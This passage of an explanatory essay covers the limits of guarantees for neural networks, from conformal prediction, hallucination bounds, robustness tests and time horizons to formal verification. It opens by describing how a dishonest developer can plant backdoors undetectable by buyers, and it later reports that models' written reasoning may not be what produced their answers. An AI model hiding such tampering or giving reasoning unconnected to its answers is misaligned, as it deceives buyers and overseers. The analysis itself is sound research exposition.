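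A buyer who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second method hides the tampering even from this buyer, but it works only for certain simple learning methods that start with a layer of random weights and train what comes after it. The dishonest developer uses the prescribed program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so that they contain a faint pattern along one secret direction. To distinguish these numbers from properly generated ones, the buyer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible for any computer.

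Both methods rest on unproved assumptions. The first assumes that forging digital signatures is infeasible. Online banking also depends on this assumption, so it would be strange to reject it only here. The second method's assumption is newer, but it is related to problems that cryptographers have studied for decades.

The result means that no general, practical procedure can reliably detect whether a finished network from an untrusted developer has a backdoor. It doesn't imply that honest training produces backdoors, or that developers can't prove anything about networks they build themselves. A buyer who supplies the random numbers and repeats the training would defeat the second method. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical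 pattern. The signature trick would also work in a hand-written program, but someone reading the source code could find the check.

### Uncertainty and conformal prediction

A network that is sometimes wrong would be much safer if it gave a warning when it was likely to be wrong, so that a person or a simpler program could take over. Most classifiers give each label a score, and the scores add up to 1 like probabilities. But the scores come from the same weights as the answer, so they can be wrong too. Platzer's network could give "dry" a score of 0.99 for a photo of a daytime storm. In Wang and colleagues' games, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

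A separate check can help, but it can also fail. *Spoofing the Latent State* tested a check that flags camera images when they differ from what the planner predicted. The check reliably caught a single altered image but missed about half of the attacks that altered successive images consistently. It never flagged altered goal pictures, because it doesn't compare them with any prediction.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s on, gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and a theorem guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability. Suppose developers want 95 percent and have 999 labelled images that they did not use in training. For each image, they compute 1 minus the network's number for the correct label, so a high score means that the network did badly. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest,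 which might be 0.9. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at most 0.9, meaning that the network gives it at least 0.1. If the network gives 0.6 to "cyclist", 0.3 to "pedestrian" and less than 0.1 to everything else, the set is {cyclist, pedestrian}, and a car designed to be cautious would prepare for either.

The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. So it is among the 950 smallest with a probability of at least 95 percent, and the set then contains the correct label. With n images and a permitted miss rate α, developers take the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and obtain

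P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y its correct label and C(X) the set. The theorem needs no assumption about the network. A poor network merely produces larger sets.

The probability is an average over all inputs, though, so it can be much lower for some kinds of input. Suppose 90 percent of images are taken in daytime, and their sets contain the correct label 99 percent of the time. The average is then 95 percent even if the sets for night images contain the correct label only 59 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. The formula would still hold, but 41 percent of the night sets would lack the correct label, which could be "pedestrian". Developers can calibrate separately for groups such as night images, but only if they have thought of the group and have enough examples of it. Vovk proved in 2012 that, without further assumptions, no such method can achieve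 the chosen probability for every individual input unless its sets are too large to be useful.

As with testing, guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes a very large number of images. For a miss rate α of one in a billion, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounds up to n + 1 unless the number of images, n, is at least 999,999,999. With fewer images, the theorem calls for the score ranked n + 1, but there are only n scores, so only the set containing every label satisfies it.

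The theorem's guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the data changes. If developers calibrate Platzer's network on its own photographs, the correct label gets a high number every time, so the threshold is strict. For a road in a daytime storm, the set would contain only the label "dry". A program that uses the size of the set to decide when to slow down would treat that label as certain.

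## Why a language model's reasoning is not a proof

Unlike an image classifier, which gives a label without reasons, a language model can write a page of argument that looks much like the derivation of the braking rule, with each line apparently following from the one before. If that page were a valid proof, it would justify its conclusion however the model had produced it, but nothing in the way a language model writes ensures that each line follows.

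### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the program runs the text so far through its trained layers and obtains a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model simply as a probability distribution D over sequences of tokens. For a text of m tokens,

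D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it.

Suppose the text so far reads "If it rains, the road is wet. The road is not wet. So it is". The model might give the token "not" a probability of 0.98, because "not" usually comes next in similar passages. In the other 2 percent of cases it writes something else, such as "raining". A symbolic prover could not take that step, because none of its rules permits it. The language model has no component that checks the new line against a rule, and it treats "raining" like any other token when it calculates what comes next. More training may raise the 0.98 to 0.9999, but it does not add this check.

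### A thousand steps in a row

Even small error rates add up over a long argument. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.999, all of them come out right with a probability of

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

A standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of N discs from one peg to another takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At the same error rate, a model would solve the puzzle without an error 36 percent of the time with 10 discs (1,023 moves) and less than 2 percent of the time with 12 discs (4,095 moves). According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula for compounding errors in 2023 to argue that language models become unreliable over long texts.

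The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) makes the same assumptions and calls the result an upper bound, because one error can make the next step harder. That claim is wrong if the error rate is an average over all steps. For example, an average of one wrong step in 1,000 could come from a burst of ten wrong steps once in every 10,000 steps, in which case about 90 percent of 1,000-step runs would contain no error.

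Errors probably do cluster. During training a model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own, which may be wrong, as *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) explains. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models the probability of failure at step t as q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the probability of failure when all earlier steps are correct and c is the influence of earlier errors. With q and c both at 0.001, the thousandth step would fail 2.7 times as often as the first. The formula has not been fitted to data. It also leaves the 37 percent chance of a flawless run unchanged, because that chance depends only on q.

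The calculation also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. This is its weakest assumption, because a model can review its work. If it repaired nine errors in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors would fall to one in 10,000 steps, and 90 percent of 1,000-step runs would end with no unrepaired errors.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested language models by planting mathematical errors in written solutions. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on average, but the drop ranged from 58 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model, to 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for a large Qwen3 model. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used the wrong number in all its later calculations without flagging it.

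Another way to catch errors is to have the model solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. If 37 percent of runs reach the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote. Voting would therefore work even if errors were independent, although *Beyond Exponential Decay* treats its success as evidence that they are not. Voting fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake, just as backup programs fail together when they share a fault.

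Under this formula, long chains of reasoning can still succeed, but meeting a strict reliability target requires a very low rate of unrepaired errors. For a 1,000-step argument to fail less than once in a billion times, that rate must be below about one in a trillion per step.

### Facts without a pattern

Language models also make mistakes on questions that require hardly any reasoning. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

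Kalai and Vempala had already found a statistical reason for such errors about arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often a new text will contain a fact the model was not trained on.

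A model that predicts text well has to allow for these new facts. It therefore gives unfamiliar statements of this kind about the right total probability, but its training data doesn't show which are true. Since far more of them are false, nearly all the unfamiliar statements it produces will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus a term for miscalibration (the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies) and some corrections that are usually small. If half of all statements about people's lunches appear only once, a well-calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

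Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that follow a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. They also find none for misreporting a document in the prompt, since a program could check the output against it. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to miscalculate a dose or misread a child's weight from a record, but it does give a reason to worry that the model will make up the weight if the record is missing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in practice and found that its strength varied a lot between models and datasets, so the bound is more useful for explaining hallucinations than for predicting them.

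### Writing and marking

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of error by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a test consists half of true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones, drawn evenly from a set of plausible falsehoods. There are |V| possible true statements and |E| false ones. We can use a language model to mark this test by accepting every statement that it would write with a probability above 1/|E|. If it marks a fraction m of the test wrongly, then

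err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model's own output is false. The term δ is a measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often the training text and the model's own text are above the threshold.

The proof adds up the two kinds of marking error. The model accepts a false statement only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements it accepts is no greater than the probability that it writes one of those it accepts. It rejects true statements below this threshold. Statements below the threshold make up the same share of the model's writing as of the training text, to within δ. True statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's writing, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The other statements it writes below the threshold are false. Adding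 the two shares gives 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If 20 percent of the training examples about birthdays concern people who appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' version of the theorem for arbitrary facts gives an error rate of at least 20 percent minus δ and some corrections. With a billion examples, the corrections total about one percentage point.

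A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and its δ is large because it doesn't imitate the training text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training.

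Later training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is nine points for t = 0.9 and would be about a billion points for an error rate of one in a billion.

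Such a rule works only if the model can estimate p accurately. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before its later training and less so afterwards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still hallucinates. A model can therefore abstain in principle, but only measurement can show how reliably a particular model does so.

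### How far the inevitability claim reaches

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much broader claim that correct answers can be defined so that every language model gets at least one input wrong. It lists all language models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s, and so on. A variation of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

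The mathematics is sound, but the proof defines the "correct" answers as whatever makes the models wrong. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about the maximum dose for a 20 kg child. The only property of neural networks it uses is that a computer can run them. The theorem also applies to symbolic programs that learn from examples, such as decision trees, so it can't be a reason to prefer symbolic systems.

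Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid errors by refusing to answer, and that the theorem doesn't cover models with external tools or databases. But they also claim, as a direct corollary, that no language model can make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids. This doesn't follow, because a given safety-critical task has one particular set of correct answers, while the theorem shows only that for each model there is some set on which it fails.

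*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to argue that no increase in scale can remove hallucination. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the position in its title. The two claims are compatible because the inputs that cause hallucinations can be infinite in number but so unusual that hardly anyone enters one. *Innovation* (2026) separates the existence of hallucinations from their rate. Safety engineers need a bound on the rate, which Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide.

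### Changing details that should not matter

A valid derivation about apples stays valid if "apples" is replaced with "pears" throughout. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether language models' reasoning also holds up under such changes. They turned 100 school-level word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on the new versions. In a further test, adding one clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models had no genuine ability to reason.

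Later work has weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. They did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses.

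*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) did include irrelevant sentences, using the same 100 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the altered versions, this percentage gives more weight to heavier changes.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
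| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences had almost no effect on the two strongest models. Golsefid also gave the models questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. The three stronger models did so only 7 to 8 percent of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, did so 47 percent of the time. Another language model did the scoring, so these figures are approximate. A dosing agent with this weakness could calculate a dose for an 80 kg baby without flagging the impossible weight.

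Some more recent models have done well on harder tests of this type. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They reversed words, wrote the text in zigzags or mixed two problems together, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and the accuracy of openly available models fell by up to 54 percent on average.

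Other results are less favourable. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs, a task with exact rules. GPT-5.2 was 99.12 percent accurate on the original inputs but 19.5 percentage points less accurate on altered ones. An ordinary interpreter, which follows the language's rules, would handle both sets equally well. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 15 points in its "thinking" mode, although o4-mini had no trouble with the noisy text in Golsefid's tests.

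### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Developers can set a model to always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt then normally produces the same output, which makes testing easier but can look like reliability. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) used this setting on 677 pairs of word problems that differed only in the characters' names or in the format of a number, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". Some models solved the original problem but got the altered version wrong, and repeating the test would normally produce the same wrong answer.

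Repeating a prompt under this setting therefore adds no evidence that the answer is right, and it can hide that the model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which was a clear sign that it was guessing. If it had given the same date three times, the guess would have looked like knowledge.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A language model may not have used the reasoning steps it wrote down, so a doctor who reads them may not learn how the model reached its recommendation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the deletions changed the answer. Models that developers had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results,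 depended more on what they wrote. When Grok 4's reasoning version answered medical exam questions, 48 percent of the deletions changed the answer.

If a model reaches the same answer without one sentence of its written reasoning, that doesn't prove the reasoning was a sham, because the model may be able to reconstruct the sentence from the rest. But *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow a chain of five or six linked facts with no written steps. On a short problem, a model could reach its answer this way and then write a justification that played no part in it.

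*Fragile Thoughts* plants errors in a model's reasoning, and the results are ambiguous for the same reason. When GPT-5.2 reaches the right answer despite a false line, it may have detected the error, or its answer may have depended little on the written steps. Only the first would be a good sign for someone who uses those steps to check the model.

As with a formal proof, a reader can check the written steps without knowing how the model arrived at them. If a doctor verifies every step and fact, the conclusion is justified, but the justification then comes from the doctor's check, which takes time and can be wrong.

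### Better models

An obvious objection is that these errors are going away. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model might solve a problem one day and fail on a similar one the next because the names had changed. Within a year, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were solving competition problems that Golikov and colleagues had scrambled far more thoroughly. Large models also recover from planted errors much better than small ones. The 2024 results did not show a permanent limit on language models, and further improvement seems likely.

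This objection is strong as a forecast of how often models will be right, but much weaker as an answer to the demand for a guarantee. The AIME papers of 2024 and 2025 contain 60 problems. By the 3/n rule, a model that solved all of them would have shown only that its error rate on similar problems is below about 5 percent. Golikov and colleagues ran the leading models eight times on each problem, which gives more information about those 60 problems but adds no new ones. GPT-5.2's result on altered program inputs shows that a model can score 99 percent on one set of questions and much lower on closely related ones.

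Mathematics is also a subject in which unreliable methods can succeed. If a model produces 100 attempts at a theorem and one is right, mathematicians can check them all and discard the other 99, but a car's failure to brake can't be discarded afterwards. Success on a very hard problem shows that a model can find an argument, but confidence that the argument is correct comes from the people or programs that check it.

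### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has measured how much a model's reliability depends on the length of a task. It defines length as the time skilled people take to do the task, and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software and research. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 percent time horizon. METR publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

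METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 42 minutes. Tasks must therefore be about seven times shorter for the model to fail one time in five instead of one time in two. The two figures may come from slightly different versions of the task collection, but the gap is large either way.

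The compounding formula predicts a smaller gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32 percent, of its 50 percent horizon. That would be 93 minutes, more than twice METR's figure. The actual gap is probably larger because tasks that take people the same time differ a lot in difficulty for the model, so it fails at some short ones too. Dividing a long job into short pieces may therefore improve reliability less than the formula predicts.

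METR warns against reading too much into these numbers. The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 50 and 80 percent horizons aren't fully independent measurements, because both come from one curve with only two parameters. METR (2026) explains in another note that a later correction to the method cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Horizons also vary by subject, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

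According to METR, some tasks are worth giving to a model only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99 percent would give a time horizon of less than a minute, but METR says its data can't support any estimate at that level. METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, which agrees with the 3/n rule, since 3/300 is 1 percent. The share of tasks containing mistakes would have to be far below 1 percent, or the model's failures would be impossible to tell from the test's. Even then, the result would be an average over the tasks METR had chosen, so a model with a 99 percent horizon of a whole day could still fail every time at a particular two-minute task that wasn't included.

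## Proving properties of a trained network

The developers of a neural network know every weight exactly, so they can prove things about it, as they can about the formula for a car's stopping distance. Programs called verifiers now do this automatically for some networks. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those that nobody thought to test.

### What a verifier has to show

Let f be the trained network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of safe outputs. The verifier has to show that

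f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

For a network that recommends drug doses, X could contain every weight from 5 to 20 kg and every age from one to six years, and Y every dose up to 300 mg. For an image classifier, X usually contains every image that differs from a given test image by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the correct label the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. A proof of it rules out adversarial changes up to that size, but only for that image.

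Most verifiers look for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. They find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property, though it may fail to prove a true one.

### A network with two units

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which are either on, passing a positive number through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative number with zero. For a given pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The function the network computes is therefore made up of linear pieces, one for each pattern that can occur.

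Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never above 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each number through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range. Adding the two ranges shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim.

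The bound is too loose because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. Splitting the problem into two cases rules this out. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is off and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit is off and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

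Each additional unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely have to check them all, because many are impossible. Also, if X is small, most units stay on or stay off for every input in X, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for those units.

### Why no known method is always fast

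Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of these problems is to decide whether a list of logical clauses can all be true together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that Edoardo Manino built from such lists. In a simplified version of his construction, the clause "a or not b or c" becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − c), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit outputs 1 if b is true and a and c are false, which is the only way to make the clause false, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when all the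 clauses are true.

A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs to penalize those values. For each input x, the expression x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) gives the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. If we add these penalties to the sum, the network can output zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that proves the output is always above zero has therefore proved that the clauses cannot all be true at once.

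NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Manino's lists have up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100 of his networks in the 2026 competition. So the theorem shows that developers can't count on getting a proof in reasonable time, but not that any particular network's properties are impossible to prove.

The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network is written down. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more units that can switch between on and off, which makes the property harder to prove even though the network's outputs stay the same.

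### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

Bound propagation reduces the need for splits by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. Its output is then never above the line that joins the two ends of its range:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, z is x₁ − x₂ and ranges from −1 to 1, so the first unit's output is at most (z + 1)/2. The second unit's input is −z, so its output is at most (1 − z)/2. Because these bounds are formulas in the inputs, the z terms cancel when the bounds are added, leaving 1. This proves the claim without any split.

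The line is still a loose bound in the middle of the range. When x₁ equals x₂, the true output is 0, but the bound remains 1. In a network with many layers, these gaps build up. The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, first adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each unit from below (the "alpha") to make the final bound as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it splits on a unit and computes new bounds for both cases, using extra variables (the "beta") to carry the information from the splits into the bounds. A graphics processor can handle thousands of these cases at once.

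Memory also limits verification, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Verifying a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units took about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Dividing the work between two processors halved this. On deeper networks, however, the method had to use plain ranges in places, and the bounds of one six-layer network loosened by several hundred. An alternative method gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39 percent.

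### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. In July 2026 the main track had 3,373 tests, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first by solving 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the test sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
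| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

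Size is not the only obstacle to a proof. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their tests remained unsolved, even though each pixel could change by only one step out of 255. Transformers multiply numbers that each depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than ReLU units. The competition results don't show how often a proof would succeed on a typical network, because the people who propose the tests often leave out the easy ones.

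Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained this way, from a set that Ladner and colleagues describe, labelled 57 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that, for 35 percent of all the photographs, the label stays correct however an attacker changes the pixels by up to 8 steps out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network labelled about 94 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 74 percent under actual attacks with the same limit. A buyer therefore has to choose between much higher accuracy under known attacks and a network whose labels are proven to withstand any attack within the limit for about a third of images.

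### Language models

Platzer puts the largest language models of 2024 at a trillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. Verifiers can handle only much smaller language models, and only for small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to prove that its most probable next token stays the same when the lists of numbers that represent the words change slightly. Proving this for larger changes would require tighter bounds.

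The number of possible inputs is also a problem. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that cannot see inside a model would, in the worst case, have to try every text in such a set, unless the set has a structure it can exploit.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters that addresses a narrower question, how likely a model's response is to break a rule. The verifier explores the most probable responses first and adds up their probabilities. If, for a certain prompt, the explored responses that obey the rule have a total probability of 97 percent and those that break it have 1 percent, the probability of a violation lies between 1 and 3 percent, because the remaining 2 percent is unexplored. This is a proof about the model's own probabilities and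 involves no sampling error, but it applies only to that prompt. The method also needs a program that can check whether a response breaks the rule.

A guarantee might also come from working out what the network computes. Researchers train stand-in networks whose units have readable labels, such as "cultivating a pathogen", and use them to interpret parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym can change many of the most active labels. In the worst layer of one stand-in for GPT-2, the labels before and after the change overlapped by only 27 percent. Part of this change comes from the model itself, since such replacements changed its next token in 21 percent of cases.

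Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between stand-in and model, working one layer at a time because the full model was too large. Retraining one stand-in cut the bound by about 90 percent, but they could still prove that only two or three of its 20 most active labels would remain in the top 20, so an auditor relying on these labels would have no proof for most of them.

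### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can be used on large networks because it only needs to run them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label.

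Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes. If an attacker shifts the image by a small distance r, the noisy copies of the shifted image mostly resemble those of the original, so the share can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that it stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winning label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so the answer can't change within the radius

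R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This radius limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values in a VGG16 input image equally could change each by only about 0.003 within this radius, which is less than one step on a 0-to-255 scale. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5.

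The program estimates p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. This chance is much easier to reduce than the failure rate of a car, because the developers choose the noise themselves and can draw as much of it as they like, whereas nobody can draw road scenes at will. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius is about 3.8σ at 99.9 percent confidence. Reducing the allowed chance of error to one in a billion lowers the radius to about 3.5σ.

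The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so a car would have to run the network many times on each image. It also doesn't show that the label is right. Platzer's rain classifier, which detects darkness instead of rain, might do very well on such a test because small changes to the pixels don't turn day into night. It could still have a certified answer of "dry" for a daytime storm.

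### Collision avoidance, from table to network

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X began as a table that rates every piece of advice in every situation. Its designers wrote a model of how two aircraft might move, with probabilities for each manoeuvre, and a program worked backwards from possible collisions to calculate the ratings. Each entry has a stated meaning, so the table counts as a symbolic system, but it is far too large for people to check by reading.

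In 2015 Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues analysed the version for large aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds at which a given piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart, under stated assumptions about how both will fly. When they compared these results with the table, they found situations in which its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The researchers could compare each piece of advice with a proved condition because the table's entries were readable, although this hadn't made the table safe.

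ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft and advises turns to the left or right. Its developers proposed replacing the table with neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Each has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, and the system follows the lowest-scoring one.

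Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, some of the proofs took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. The network violated the property in 47 of them. A violation isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, another property is that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates it may only output an unnecessary turn command.

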